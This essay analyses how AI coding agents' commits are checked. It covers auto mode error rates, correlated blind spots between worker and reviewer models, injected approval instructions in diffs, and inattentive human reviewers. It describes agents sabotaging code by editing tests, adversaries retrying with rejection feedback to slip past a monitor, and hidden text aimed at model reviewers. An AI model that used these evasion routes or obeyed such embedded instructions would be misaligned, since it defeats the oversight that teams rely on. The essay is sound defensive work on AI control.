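Anthropic has published error rates for auto mode, the Claude Code feature that checks actions in place of the user. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again with careful reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the full process missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees.

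Suppose a check with these rates examines 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad. It catches 83 and misses 17. It also stops about 40 of the 9,900 good items, so about a third of its stops are false alarms. If only ten of the 10,000 items were bad, it would catch about eight and still stop about 40 good ones, so five out of six stops would be false alarms.

The quick first answer has different error rates, and a team could in principle use it alone:

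| | First answer only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items missed, out of 100 | 7 | 17 |
| Good items stopped, out of 9,900 | 842 | 40 |

Anthropic's choice of the whole process makes sense for commands, because an agent runs so many that 842 interruptions would be intolerable. A team makes far fewer commits, and holding one back for a closer look does less harm than letting sabotage through, so the team might reasonably prefer something nearer the left-hand column for commits.

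The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The rates also apply to single actions, and auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Anthropic lets these edits through partly because people can review them later using version control. But a commit consists of those edits, so the published rates don't measure how well auto mode would review one. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A commit reviewer instead has to judge whether hundreds of lines of code do anything harmful.

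Error rates vary widely with the test cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped. It never checked edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of these actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

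Auto mode had lower miss rates in more recent tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also reports that in an earlier test, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Across these tests, the overall miss rate for this one product ranged from 5.7% to 81%, depending on the version and the test cases, and none of the tests involved reviewing commits.

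A deliberate adversary can also try again. If a check misses 17% of bad items and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.83^*k*

This is 43% for three attempts and 84% for ten. Real attempts aren't independent. Submitting the same change twice may well produce the same verdict, while a worker that reads the reasons for each rejection can improve its next attempt. An honest worker needs those reasons to correct its mistakes, so limiting the number of attempts is a better compromise than withholding all the reasons. Auto mode hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the session if no user is available. A commit step could be stricter by involving a person after a single rejection for suspected sabotage.

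### When the worker and reviewer share a blind spot

A model reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason that the coding agent introduced it. GitHub's detection job uses the same model as the agent by default, and OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer used the same underlying model in December 2025.

Two checks that each miss 17% of bad changes would together miss 2.9% if their errors were independent, but still 17% if they missed exactly the same changes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are closer to the second case because they share training data and design. It adds that a reviewer with no outside specification "checks the code against itself, not against intent".

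Evidence from other tasks supports the concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites one set of benchmarks on which two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. However, most of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can't search for evidence as a code reviewer can.

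OpenAI tested its own reviewer for this problem. The reviewer's comments led authors to change their code 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of the time on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's work. But these rates measure only how useful its comments were, so they don't account for faults that both the writer and the reviewer missed. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found more of the bugs in human-written code.

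Using a model from another developer as the reviewer helps, but only to a degree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but it didn't reduce how often both models accepted a false claim and rejected the true one. Comparing the two models' answers can't reveal these errors, because the answers agree.

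A better remedy is to give the reviewer a test or written requirement that neither model wrote. In the example, the trusted side can run the original billing test, taken from the starting commit, on the worker's new code. If the original test fails and the edited version passes, the worker has changed what the test requires, and someone needs to decide whether the task justified the change. A written requirement that invoice totals must stay the same would answer that question. This remedy works only where somebody has specified the right behaviour, and few projects have tests or requirements for everything a hostile change might affect.

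### Instructions hidden in the change

A code comment, file name or pull request description that the worker wrote could contain an instruction to approve the change, and a model reviewer might follow it. Anthropic's checker avoids much of this risk because it never sees the agent's messages or tool results, but a commit reviewer has to see the diff.

OWASP advises teams to treat all pull request text as if an attacker controlled it, and to filter it before a model reads it. It also recommends scanning for invisible characters and characters that change the order in which text is displayed, because these can make what a person sees differ from what a program processes. But code is harder to filter than a description, because removing text can hide what the reviewer is looking for.

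The best protection is to limit what a misled reviewer can do. OWASP is particularly concerned about review bots that hold an organisation's credentials, since a malicious pull request could manipulate such a bot into acting against the organisation. A reviewer with no credentials, no write permission and only a fixed form to fill in can do little worse than give the wrong verdict. If it wrongly passes a change, the change must still satisfy the fixed rules before it can be committed. Text in a change that appears to address the reviewer is also a good reason to refer the change to a person, since legitimate code rarely needs such text.

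### Reviewers who stop looking

The altered billing test eventually reaches a person, who may not examine it carefully either. In a June 2026 experiment by Ye and colleagues, 94% of the 107 participants failed to detect covert sabotage in code, and 56% accepted the code despite a warning.

Those percentages cover only cases where sabotage is present, so they don't measure how often real changes contain sabotage or how often people would wrongly reject good code. The 56% rate comes from at most 107 people, which makes it uncertain by at least nine percentage points either way. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a warning is enough. GitHub's detection job turns a doubtful finding into a review requesting changes, so someone must at least act before the merge, though that person may still dismiss the review.

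Anthropic measured attention to permission requests in a much larger study of single commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

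The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real system. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the setting was the same throughout.

People seem to pay more attention to decisions worth making. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This difference is consistent with people reading plans but approving commands without reading them, though plans may also be wrong more often.

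This is a reason to send human reviewers a few clearly defined cases. A team might require human review for changes to existing tests, protected files, and login or payment code, and for any change on which the model reviewer and the fixed rules give different results. The reviewer should be given a specific question. For the billing test, the reviewer could see the old and new assertions side by side, with the results of running both, and decide whether the task justified the difference.

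A reviewer who is asked a narrow question can also overlook everything else. OWASP says the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is concentrating on the requested change and missing edits to other files. It recommends reviewing every file separately and never approving from the summary alone. This is practical only for small changes, so a team could have the commit step refuse changes too large for one person to read properly.

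A team can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a change with a known fault into the queue and recording how many reviewers notice. The commit step is set to refuse the change whatever the reviewer decides. In Anthropic's study, likewise, approving the dangerous command never caused it to run.
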